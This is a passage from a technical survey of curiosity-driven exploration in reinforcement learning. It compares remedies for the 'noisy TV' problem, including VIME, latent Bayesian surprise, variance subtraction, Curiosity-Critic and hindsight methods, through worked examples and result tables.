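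The division in step 3 makes the reward vulnerable to noise. It keeps the reward at a usable scale as the model improves, but it also cancels any decline that all transitions share. If the gain from every transition, including the television's, falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the normalised rewards stay the same. A noisy transition that still produces a larger divergence than its neighbours therefore still earns a larger reward.

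Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks. Counting visits was impractical in the larger ones because, for example, one walking robot's states and actions have 26 dimensions, so even ten bins per dimension would require a table with 10²⁶ entries. In three tasks, the agent received a reward only if a car escaped a valley, a pole pointed upwards or a running robot moved forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached these goals, and agents rewarded for the same network's prediction error also did badly. With ten runs per task, VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also learned coordinated swimming movements in a harder task where a two-link robot collects apples and avoids bombs.

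These experiments support information gain as a way to explore, but none of them included a noisy TV. Houthooft and colleagues also connect information gain to learning progress, through Schmidhuber's earlier proposal to reward an agent for compressing its history better. They show that, if the variational beliefs were exact, this reward would equal the divergence that measures information gain, with the old and new beliefs swapped. Swapping them made no significant difference in their tests, probably because the two divergences are almost equal when beliefs change only slightly.

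### Latent Bayesian surprise

VIME needs a trial update for every transition. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, avoid it by measuring belief change somewhere else. Their world model describes each outcome with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that the agent never observes directly. Three networks train together:

- The latent prior predicts z from the current state and action.
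- The latent posterior infers z after also seeing the next state s′.
- The reconstruction network produces s′ from z.

The training objective and the reward are

objective = log p(s′ | z) − β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

intrinsic reward = KL(posterior ‖ prior)

Computing the reward takes one pass through the networks. In the control experiments, a run took 5–10% longer than with a prediction-error reward, while VIME was about 200% slower.

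To test the method with noise, Mazzaglia and colleagues used the Mountain Car task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added one number to the observation and gave the agent a remote control that replaced that number with a random value between −1 and 1. In one version the car stayed frozen while the agent used the remote, and in the other it coasted without power. The agents received no extrinsic reward. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and velocity that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

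| Reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car coasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |

Both agents with belief-based rewards kept most of their coverage, while the prediction-error agent lost most of its coverage. VIME's drop to 69.4% confirms that an agent rewarded for approximate information gain can still waste time on noise. In a variant of Pathak and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, latent Bayesian surprise ended up rewarding predictable and random transitions about equally.

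Mazzaglia and colleagues explain the robustness by rewriting their reward as

intrinsic reward = cross-entropy between posterior and prior − entropy of the posterior

They read this as seeking surprise while avoiding random states. That reading is doubtful, because the posterior already takes s′ into account. Once the agent has seen how a coin landed, the posterior's entropy is low however random the flip was, so subtracting that entropy does not remove the noise.

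### Beliefs about the state and beliefs about the rules

VIME measures changes in the agent's beliefs about the rules, such as how often a coin shows +1, while latent Bayesian surprise measures changes in its beliefs about the current state, such as which side is up. Suppose a coin that the agent knows is fair lands under a cup, and the agent lifts the cup. Its belief about which side is up goes from 50–50 to certain, a change of 1 bit, but its belief about the coin's odds doesn't change. Rewarding belief change about the rules therefore gives 0 bits, while rewarding belief change about the state gives 1 bit on every flip.

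If the agent observes the state completely, the information it gains about the state equals the entire predictive entropy, so rewarding that information is the same as rewarding surprisal. For a perfectly understood coin, this entropy is all noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) leaves state information out of the reward and keeps only information about the rules.

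Partial observation changes the amounts. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, works out the case of a hidden number that the agent sees through a noisy sensor. If all the noise is normally distributed, the expected gain about the number is

½ log₂(1 + uncertainty about the state / sensor noise)

where both quantities are variances. When the uncertainty is 2, a sensor with a noise variance of 1 provides 0.79 bits and one with a variance of 5 only 0.24 bits. Sensor noise therefore makes a place less attractive, provided the model recognises it as sensor noise. Randomness in the state itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the hidden number takes a random step of variance 1 before every observation and the sensor noise is also 1. The gain settles at 0.69 bits per observation and stays there forever, even though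 the agent knows both variances exactly.

State information can still be useful. An agent that walks closer to read a sign learns nothing about the rules of the world, but it may need the information on it. However, an agent rewarded for gaining state information while exploring can keep earning that reward indefinitely wherever the state keeps changing at random.

The setting β decides how much of this noise latent Bayesian surprise rewards. Suppose the agent knows the rules, the next state contains normally distributed noise of variance v, and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. Recording the noise in z improves the reconstruction but costs β for each unit of divergence. The best compromise leaves an average reward for noise of

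½ log₂(v / β) bits if v is larger than β, and 0 otherwise

With a variance of 1, the reward for noise is 1.66 bits when β is 0.1 and zero when β is 2. Mazzaglia and colleagues used 0.1 for their ordinary control tasks and 2 for the noisy ones. The higher value may well explain part of the robustness in the table, because the model then learns to leave noise out of z. However, a model that leaves out variation below β also leaves out small differences the agent could have learned about.

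*DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, December 2025), a robot-exploration system, has the same ambiguity. Chakraborty trained a simulated ground vehicle that senses distances with 360 laser beams. Its world model keeps a memory of the past and a latent description of the current situation. The intrinsic reward is half the divergence between the description inferred with the latest scan and the one predicted without it. Chakraborty describes this as measuring the model's "surprise or prediction error", which is accurate because the divergence concerns the current state, not the model's rules.

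Removing the curiosity reward lowered the vehicle's exploration score by 38%, from 210 to 130, in a layout of rooms and corridors. Chakraborty also tested the vehicle among five to eight randomly moving obstacles, where it collided in 14% of episodes, compared with 41% for soft actor-critic. But the vehicle had trained only in the layout without moving obstacles, and its policy was fixed during the evaluation, so it could not have learned to follow the obstacles for the curiosity reward. If it trained among them, every scan would reveal where they had just moved, and the reward would continue after the model had learned everything about how they move. Only the penalty for coming too close would discourage the vehicle from watching them.

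### The price of exact beliefs

Exact information gain is usually impossible to compute, because Bayes' rule divides by p(s′ | h), which requires a sum over every candidate, and the number of candidates grows too quickly. Aslanides and colleagues note that a 6 × 6 grid with two possible types of tile already has 2³⁶ ≈ 70 billion possible layouts. They avoid listing the layouts by keeping a separate belief about each tile, so the computation needed for an update no longer grows with the size of the grid. This works because they know in advance that the world consists of separate tiles, but an agent with a camera has no such list of parts.

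When an agent's beliefs cover all computable environments, the difficulty is one of principle. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for a finite planning horizon, an algorithm can approach a nearly optimal policy for the knowledge-seeking agent by revising its answer as it runs. However, nobody can tell in general when the answer has become good enough. The agent is therefore useful as a definition of good exploration but not as a design to implement.

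Practical methods replace the posterior with something easier to compute. An ensemble compares a handful of models instead of all candidates. Furutanpey and Dustdar replace the gain with a function of visit counts, citing earlier work in which the inverse of an estimated count is an upper bound on information gain. Their counts cover only the part of the state that the agent controls, so someone must first separate the agent's position from the television. Elmoznino and colleagues hoped to estimate the gain from the prediction errors of a pretrained sequence model, but proved that this can't be done without bias in general.

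#### Dependence on the prior

The first television frame provides 56 bits because the agent assumes that the pixels have unrelated frequencies. If the agent knew that all 200 pixels shared one unknown frequency, the first frame would amount to 200 flips of a single coin and provide only 3.2 bits, and the second frame would add 0.5 bits. The agent would then leave the same screen much sooner.

Overconfidence instead makes an agent undervalue observations that could correct it. In the earlier example of a display that either follows a fair coin or is stuck at +1, an agent with even odds expected to gain 0.31 bits from its first observation. If it starts out 99% sure that the coin is fair, it expects only 0.01 bits, so it will turn to almost any other source of information before it checks the display. And if the agent gives the true rule a probability of zero, no observation can correct that.

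A partial reply is that seeking information gain can itself remedy a bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, which seeks only extrinsic reward, can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. Suppose it is 99% sure that every neighbouring square is a trap. It never moves, so it never discovers that the squares are safe. A knowledge-seeking agent may also stay put at first, but once it has nothing left to learn where it is, even a small chance of learning something is a reason to move. A proposed agent called BayesExp normally pursues extrinsic reward, but spends a stretch of time seeking information whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold. Its average performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in the long run, while AIXI's is not. Seeking information does not help if the agent gives zero probability to the squares being safe, because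 the expected gain from moving is then zero too.

#### Scaling to images

A Bayesian neural network that predicts pixels must maintain beliefs about a large number of weights and update those beliefs for each image. Compressing the image first can reduce this work. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies a method like VIME to a learned latent space, so the beliefs are still about the rules, but the rules govern a short description instead of an image. Latent Bayesian surprise also uses a short description, but it does not maintain beliefs about the rules.

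When a model compresses its observations, its curiosity reward depends on which details the compression keeps. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested their reward on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, with the model reconstructing either raw pixels or the output of a fixed random network. The pixel version did significantly worse in all nine games. They suggest that errors in irrelevant details dominate when a model has to predict whole images. They used random features for convenience and expected that better ones exist. Leaving the television out of the compressed description would protect almost any curiosity reward from being distracted by it, whereas even an exact Bayesian learner has 200 frequencies to learn if the description keeps every pixel of the screen.

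## Estimating the noise and subtracting it

An agent that knew the noise floor of every transition could subtract it from the prediction-error reward. In the two-room example, it would earn 4, 1, 0.25 and so on in room A and nothing in room B. This would take little computation, because prediction error needs only one world model and the subtraction adds almost nothing. But the noise floor is hard to estimate, because the agent observes only its total error and has to work out how much of it is noise while the world model is still learning.

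### A world model with two outputs

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, train a world model with two outputs, or heads, and call the resulting agents Aleatoric Mapping Agents (AMAs). For each value j in the next observation, such as the brightness of one pixel, the mean head outputs a prediction μ̂ⱼ. The variance head outputs σ̂ⱼ², an estimate of how widely the outcome scatters around that prediction. Both depend on the current observation and action, so the model can predict a high variance after a press of the remote control and a low one in a corridor. The reward is

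reward = Σ (s′ⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)² − η × Σ σ̂ⱼ²

where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. Mavor-Parker and colleagues intend this variance to stand for the noise term in the decomposition of squared error.

Nobody tells the network how noisy a transition is. The variance head learns from the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model treats each value as normally distributed, training minimises

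loss = Σ [(s′ⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)² / σ̂ⱼ² + λ log σ̂ⱼ²]

A high predicted variance shrinks the first term, which helps wherever errors are large. The second term rises with the variance, so predicting a high variance everywhere would not pay. If the average squared error on a pixel is E, the loss is lowest at σ̂² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the variance head therefore learns the average squared error. Once the mean head has settled on the best possible prediction, that average is the noise floor, and the expected reward for watching noise becomes

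(1 − η/λ) × noise floor

The noise cancels exactly when η equals λ. A larger η penalizes the agent for watching noise, and a smaller η leaves some of the original attraction to it.

### Digits, rooms and photographs

The simplest test reused the predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits from the ensemble experiments. As before, a network without a variance head kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs. The AMA network learned to predict high variance across most of the second image in those pairs, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal.

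In MiniGrid, agents explored four or six connected rooms for a combination of intrinsic and extrinsic reward. The action "done", otherwise useless, replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without this noise, agents using AMA or plain prediction error visited more states than those using extrinsic reward alone. With it, the prediction-error agent visited far fewer states, while the AMA agent visited almost as many as before. An ensemble also kept its advantage, but RND, which had done well without the noise, did poorly with it.

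A harder test used *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a random greyscale photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, tiled to fill the screen. The agents received no extrinsic reward, and their game scores measured exploration. Without the photographs, AMA nearly matched plain prediction error on pixels, but RND and inverse-dynamics features did better. With the photographs, AMA did better than all three and ensemble disagreement.

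The photographs trapped RND even though they come from a finite set, the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. If each viewing halved the predictor's error on one photograph without changing its error on the others, as in the earlier calculation, the expected reward would fall below 1% of its starting value only after about 300,000 viewings. Mavor-Parker and colleagues likewise suggest that RND and ensembles fail when a trap contains many novel states. This explanation is less convincing for ensembles, because the ensemble coped with the random numbers in MiniGrid, which form far more than 50,000 combinations.

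They also tried a television in *Super Mario Bros.* that showed independent random pixels. AMA was again the only method that did not fail badly, and the ensemble did considerably worse than it had with photographs. AMA's score declined slightly late in training, but the other curiosity methods declined similarly when they ran for longer, probably because little novelty was left to find.

The comparison in the two games somewhat favours AMA, because Mavor-Parker and colleagues searched for good AMA settings in MiniGrid and tried the promising ones on the games, but ran the established methods with their default settings.

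### When the variance adapts before the mean

The variance head learns the average squared error, whatever causes it. That average equals the noise floor only after the mean head has learned all it can. Suppose the variance head adapts before the mean head does in room A. The mean head still predicts 0, so each visit produces a squared error of 4 and the variance head learns to predict 4. With η = 1, the reward is 4 − 4 = 0, although the agent has learned nothing about what the room displays. With η = 2, the setting in the two games, the reward is 4 − 2 × 4 = −4.

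The likelihood loss can prolong this mistake because it divides the squared error by the predicted variance. The mean head's training signal is a quarter as strong at a variance of 4 as at a variance of 1, so a variance estimate that is too high slows the learning that would correct it.

Equal speeds don't solve the problem either. In the next table, the mean prediction in room A moves halfway towards 2 on each visit, and the predicted variance in both rooms starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each squared error. The mean prediction for the coin stays at 0, and η and λ are both 1.

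| Visit | Squared error in A | Predicted variance in A | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.88 | −0.81 | 0.13 |

The agent receives a reward of 4 on its first visit to room A and a penalty on every later visit, even though it is still learning there, so the coin is the better choice from the second visit on. Over infinitely many visits, the penalties exactly cancel the first reward.

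The variance head predicts the expected error, as the confidence module did in Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, but the reward has the opposite sign. Schmidhuber rewarded c − e, the expected error minus the actual error, while AMA with η = λ = 1 rewards e − c. AMA therefore rewards errors larger than the agent has come to expect. This works in places the agent has never seen, but it penalises steady learning.

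Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from learnable error, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. The reward may therefore become less trustworthy the further an agent explores. To limit the harm, their agents choose actions partly at random, which helps them move on when the reward is misleading. In MiniGrid, they also clip rewards so that an overestimated variance can't produce a penalty. In the games, they use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update, and they suggest that this reduces the damage from an occasional bad reward.

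These measures limit the effects of a wrong estimate but do not correct the estimate. Still, AMA explored about as well as plain prediction error when there was no television, so the failure in room A was not the main influence on exploration in the environments tested.

### Choosing how much to subtract

Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied η and λ in both settings. The scores below are the farthest distance reached in *Super Mario Bros.* and the number of new states in MiniGrid. The MiniGrid figures come from an early version of the code and cover only one of 16 parallel agents.

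| Environment | η | λ | η/λ | Score without TV | Score with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
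| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |

The Mario results fit the formula for noise. The television reduced the distance agents travelled only when η/λ was below 1, which is when noise still earns a positive reward. The agent that subtracted the least went farther than the others without the television, but it went the shortest distance when the television was present.

In MiniGrid, a ratio of 1 was not enough. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the sparse observations there, which make the network less likely to predict a high variance. Clipping may also have contributed. If a display shows normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and the variance head has learned this correctly, the reward averages zero before clipping. Clipping the negative rewards raises the average to 0.48 per visit, and it stays there however often the agent returns. With λ = 0.1, the predicted variance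 is ten times too high, and the average clipped reward falls to 0.003.

The low λ that protects the agent from noise also worsens the problem in room A. If the variance head learns to predict ten times the average squared error, an unfamiliar outcome must be far more surprising than usual to produce any reward.

### A critic that learns the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang separate the estimate of the noise from the world model's own training. Their method, Curiosity-Critic, begins with an ambitious goal. After each update of the world model, the agent should receive a reward for the improvement on everything it has experienced so far:

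rewardₜ = Σ [e(i | θₜ) − e(i | θₜ₊₁)], summed over all transitions i up to time t

Here e(i | θₜ) is the error of the world model at time t on transition i. Computing this sum directly would mean running the model over the agent's whole history at every step.

The sum becomes simpler when the agent adds up its rewards over a whole run without discounting. Consider a transition first visited at step 3 of a ten-step run. It contributes

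(e₃ − e₄) + (e₄ − e₅) + … + (e₁₀ − e₁₁) = e₃ − e₁₁

where eₜ is the error on that transition under the model at time t. All the intermediate errors cancel. Each transition therefore contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training, and the agent can assign this difference to the step on which the visit took place. With discounting, the simplified sum is an upper bound on the original one and approaches it as the discount factor approaches 1.

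The agent can't know its final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang make two approximations. They replace the final model with one that has learned all it can, and they replace its error on the single observed outcome with its average error over possible outcomes. This gives

reward = current error − noise floor

With the final model replaced, the reward no longer depends on whether the model retains what it learned. Suppose again that training elsewhere moves the prediction in room A from 2 back to 1 whenever the agent leaves. Under the exact sum, return trips earn nothing in total if the model has forgotten the room again by the end of the run. The approximate reward is 1 on every return, because the squared error is 1 and the noise floor is 0. This gives the agent a reason to relearn what its model has forgotten, but it also lets the agent collect the reward repeatedly for relearning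 the same thing.

A small neural network, the critic, estimates the noise floor during training. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The world model makes its prediction, and the agent records the error.
2. The world model trains on the observed outcome.
3. The agent measures the updated model's error on the same outcome, and the critic trains to predict this post-update error from the state and action.
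4. The reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's new estimate, with negative values set to zero.
5. The policy trains on the reward and chooses the next action.

Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic should learn faster than the world model because it has to predict only the size of the error, not what will happen. They show that older rewards correspond to cruder estimates of the floor. A floor of zero gives the prediction-error reward, which is correct only in a deterministic environment. Using the current outcome's post-update error as the floor, without a critic, gives one-step learning progress.

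If the world model is too simple for its environment, the estimated noise floor includes error that a better model could remove. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage because it directs the agent towards what its current model can learn.

### The bias in the critic's target

The critic's target has the same flaw as one-step learning progress, because the agent measures the post-update error on the outcome that the model has just trained on. For a model that moves a fraction α of the way towards each outcome, the critic's estimate of the squared error on pure noise becomes

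(1 − α)² × noise floor

if the model was already making the best possible prediction. With half steps, the critic's estimate for the coin is 0.25 instead of 1, and the agent earns 0.75 for every flip. With α = 0.01, the estimate is 0.98 and the agent earns only 0.02. Bhaskara and Wang's experiments use the distance between prediction and outcome instead of its square, so the corresponding factor is 1 − α. In either case, the bias is small only if the model learns in small steps.

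Small steps cause a different problem in room A. With α = 0.01, one update reduces a squared error of 4 to about 3.92. A critic that predicted this post-update error perfectly would leave a reward of only 0.08, although the true noise floor is zero. A perfect critic would make the expected reward equal to one-step learning progress in every situation. With a fixed α, that reward ranks places in the same order as prediction error.

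Curiosity-Critic nevertheless produced a more accurate world model than one-step progress, RND or visit counts in a grid world with a noisy half. The derivation alone does not explain this advantage. The critic probably helps by sharing information between cells in the same row or column. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor after 400 of 35,000 steps. A learnable cell would then still earn a reward if its error was larger than the critic predicted from similar cells.

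Errors in the critic's noise estimate don't all correct themselves. If the estimate is too low for a noisy transition, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic receives more data. Bhaskara and Wang describe this as a self-correcting loop. But if the estimate is too high for a learnable transition, the reward is zero and the agent has no reason to collect the data that would lower the estimate. In the grid world, the estimate for learnable cells rose during the first 500 or so steps, while the world model was still poor, and then fell as the model improved. The agent took 30% of its actions at random, which would have brought it back to cells whose noise the critic had overestimated. The critic has not yet been tested on images.

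### Explaining the noise afterwards

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) give the noise to the model as an input instead of estimating how much there is. They use the example of a bet that a hidden die will show 6. A player who loses could not have predicted the loss, but can conclude afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. Given that fact, the outcome is obvious to someone who knows the rules, and they have nothing to learn from further bets.

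The mathematical basis is that one can describe any random transition as a fixed function of three inputs:

s′ = f(s, a, z)

where z contains all the randomness and is independent of the state s and the action a. This works even if the odds differ between places. Suppose one coin shows +1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3. In both cases, z can be a random number between 0 and 1, and f gives +1 if z is below 0.6 for the first coin or below 0.3 for the second. The odds are part of f, which the agent can learn.

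Three networks train together:

- The generator receives s, a and the actual outcome s′, and produces z.
- The reconstructor receives s, a and z, and tries to reproduce s′.
- The critic estimates how much z reveals about s and a. It learns to tell the z that belongs to a transition from those of other transitions.

The intrinsic reward is

reward = (1/λ) × ‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | s, a) / p(z)]

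with a new constant λ that balances the two terms. The first term is the error that remains after the fact. The second averages zero when z is independent of the state and action, and is positive otherwise. The generator and reconstructor train to make this sum small, while the agent looks for places where it is still large.

Without the second term, the generator could copy the outcome into z, so the reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would never be curious. The second term penalizes such copying. If z is a copy of the display and the agent visits both rooms equally often, z identifies the room, because 2 appears only in room A and +1 or −1 only in room B. The second term is then 1 bit per visit. The networks can bring both terms to zero only if the reconstructor learns that room A always shows 2, so that z no longer has to carry this information. z can then encode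 which side of the coin came up in room B, and a random side that the reconstructor ignores in room A. AMA's variance head, by contrast, can cancel the error in room A without the model learning what the room displays.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the reward is at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true transition probabilities to the learned ones, so a low reward would guarantee an accurate model. They also prove that the reward reaches zero if the networks can represent the environment and training finds the best solution. However, the upper limit on λ changes during training. Once z fully determines an outcome from a finite set and is independent of s and a, λ must be at most 1/π ≈ 0.32. The experiments used λ = 1, so the guarantee does not cover them at that point.

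### Tests of the hindsight method

Jarrett and colleagues added their method to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for its errors in predicting learned features of future observations, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They first tested it in a maze with four movable blocks and a marker behind each. The agents saw only a 5 × 5 area around themselves and received no extrinsic reward. Each method was run three times.

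| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four |
| Blocks move at random | Rarely got beyond the second marker | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels on a quarter of frames | Did worse still | Did worse | Did as well as before, after a slightly longer start |
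| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Chose to do nothing, endlessly | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress on intrinsic reward alone, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two agents found about the same number of rooms, so the extra networks did not reduce exploration in a nearly deterministic game. BYOL-Hindsight also outperformed BYOL-Explore in most of the ten difficult Atari games tested with sticky actions, though this comparison used only one run per game.

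Another test in *Montezuma's Revenge* added noise to every pixel. The noise carried over from frame to frame, and the agent's action determined whether it changed by small or large random amounts. An encoder can't easily discard this noise because it overlaps with the game image and depends on what the agent does. BYOL-Explore's performance dropped sharply, and BYOL-Hindsight's dropped less.

The method depends on the critic detecting predictable information in z. In theory, the critic's estimate never exceeds the true dependence, and equals it only with an ideal critic and unlimited comparison samples. With a weak critic, information about the state can leak into z. The reconstruction then succeeds even though the model has not learned the environment, so the reward for real novelty is too low.

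Jarrett and colleagues looked for such leakage by training separate networks to predict the next features from different inputs. With sticky actions, predictions were worst from z alone, better from the state and action, and best from all three. They conclude that some leakage occurs but the second term removes much of it. In another test, they added a strip of random patches to the game image, with probabilities that depended on the action. A network that received only z could reproduce neither the game nor the strip. When it also received the action, it reproduced the strip well but still not the game, which is the expected result if z contains little besides the randomness.

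## Which remedy holds up best when noise is injected

Almost every remedy has passed a noise test designed by its inventors. Those tests can't be used to rank the remedies because they differ in environment, learning algorithm and kind of noise. Three later studies ran several remedies side by side. Bhaskara and Wang used a small grid to compare rewards that need only one world model. Hou and colleagues compared learning progress with an ensemble, RND, variance subtraction and other methods. Joseph and colleagues compared seven rewards on five tasks with action-triggered noise. None of these studies included every remedy, and in each one the researchers' own method performed best overall.

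### A grid that is half noise

In Bhaskara and Wang's 30 × 30 grid, each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the cells in the right half show static. Neighbouring cells on the left show shifted copies of each other's patterns. The world model receives only the agent's row and column and predicts the pixels. The score is the model's average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual pixels. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07.

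| Reward | Final error | Standard deviation over five runs | Late steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor (oracle) | 1.736 | 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Error minus a learned critic's estimate | 1.858 | 0.080 | 70.9% |
| The same, with a lookup table as critic | 1.912 | 0.070 | 32.0% |
| RND on position | 2.220 | 0.109 | 52.8% |
| None (random walk) | 2.348 | 0.377 | 42.6% |
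| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 0.794 | 58.7% |
| RND on observations | 6.842 | 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | 0.147 | about 0% |

When the reward was prediction error or RND on observations, the world model predicted the left half about as poorly as the constant guess did. Both agents moved into the noise and stayed there.

Even the learned neural critic's worst run, which ended with an error of 1.975, beat the best run of every reward without a critic. The neural critic closed 80% of the gap between the random walk and the oracle, while RND on position closed 21%. The lookup table did almost as well as the neural critic in the end, but its agent needed 25,300 steps to bring the error below 3.0, compared with 13,400 for the neural critic's agent. The table was slower because it can't use what it learns in one cell to make estimates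 for another.

The random walk did well because of the layout. The agent starts at the boundary between the halves, no walls block it, and 35,000 steps are enough for an average of 39 visits to each cell. After a thousand steps or so on a grid this size, a random walk's position no longer depends on which half it started in. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do far worse in a maze, where an agent rarely reaches distant rooms by chance.

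RND on position did not clearly beat the random walk. The random walk had the lower error in three of the five runs, and its average is worse only because of one run with a high error (3.080). Without that run, its average would be 2.165. This result is expected because RND on position doesn't favour the learnable half.

One-step progress did worse than the random walk in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the randomness of a single sample, but the grid's noise is unusually steady. If the model predicts 0.5 for each pixel, its error is 7.07 whichever pixels appear. The same-sample flaw is a more likely cause, because it rewards the agent for noise at nearly every visit.

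The result for visit counts is odd. Bhaskara and Wang say that the agent wasted too many visits on noisy cells, yet it spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random walk did, and its error was more than twice as high. The way they scaled the rewards, rather than counting itself, may have contributed to the high error. They divided every reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. An agent that moves among cells it has visited about 100 times earns a count reward of about 0.1 at every step, with hardly any variation, so the scaled reward can become very large. Unvisited cells keep their starting value of 3, so the agent may then prefer familiar ones.

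The grid also makes the critic's task easy. Because the noise has nearly constant strength, the critic can estimate the noise floor from a few samples and use one value for all 450 noisy cells. Noise that varied in strength from place to place would be a harder test. The policy is also shortsighted, usually moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest running average of past rewards. The experiment therefore shows where a reward keeps an agent, but not whether it can lead the agent across a building.

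### Learning progress against its rivals

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), went through a wider range of tests. In the handwritten-digits test, its rewards for predictable and random transitions were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The rewards from Aleatoric Mapping Agents (AMA), which subtracts a predicted variance, took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for random transitions until then. EDT, which rewards observations far from anything seen in the current episode, gave higher rewards for random transitions throughout.

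The digits test measures only rewards, since no agent chooses what to look at. It also can't be used to rank the leading remedies, because ensemble disagreement and latent Bayesian surprise had already passed versions of it.

#### The maze

The 3D maze has three rooms and 2,176 reachable states. Agents saw colour images and received no extrinsic reward. Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times in three versions: without noise, with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and with an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited 1,347.6 states on average over the three versions, 95.3 more than agents using the next-best method.

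LPM visited 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, so its average implies about 1,269 without noise, slightly fewer than EDT's 1,276. LPM therefore explored about 165 more states with the noisy wall than without noise. The theory of learning progress does not predict this increase. It may come from chance or some side effect of the wall, but it is larger than LPM's average lead over its closest rival.

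The settings may also have favoured LPM. Every method's intrinsic reward had a weight of 1, although the rewards come in different units. The policy also received a bonus for keeping its actions random, with a weight of 0.03. Next to that bonus, a reward that rarely exceeds 0.01 would have little influence, and the agent would move almost at random. LPM is less exposed to this problem because it compares logarithms, so halving the squared error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error was large or small. Bhaskara and Wang, by contrast, tried to put their rewards on a common scale, though this may have affected the visit counts.

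Each maze run lasted 50,000 steps, with a policy update every 64 steps, so the policy changed fewer than 800 times. Hou and colleagues claim that LPM's reward becomes useful sooner than the others, and runs this short are a reasonable test of that claim, but they can't show whether the slower methods would have caught up.

#### MountainCar

The MountainCar results give the clearest numbers. The table shows the share of the state space that each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

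| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 9.5 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 30.2 | 33% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 17.5 | 38% |
| Variance subtraction (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 19.8 | 60% |

LPM lost the least coverage and had the highest score with noise. But its 6-point lead over the ensemble is within the spread of the five runs. With so few runs, a 6-point gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 4 points. Without noise, the ensemble leads by more than twice as much.

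The data support calling LPM the most robust remedy, but not the best one. Averaging the two conditions, as Hou and colleagues did in the maze, puts the ensemble first with 76.1%, against 71.8% for LPM. Taking the averages at face value, someone who didn't know whether a task contained such noise should choose LPM only if the chance of noise was above 71%.

The loss under noise can also mislead by itself, because a method that explores badly has little coverage to lose. RND lost fewer points than the ensemble but ended with less than half its coverage. The problem is more extreme in Joseph and colleagues' maze with a simulated four-legged robot, where RND got stuck near the start both with and without noise, so its small loss there isn't evidence that it resists noise.

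#### Atari

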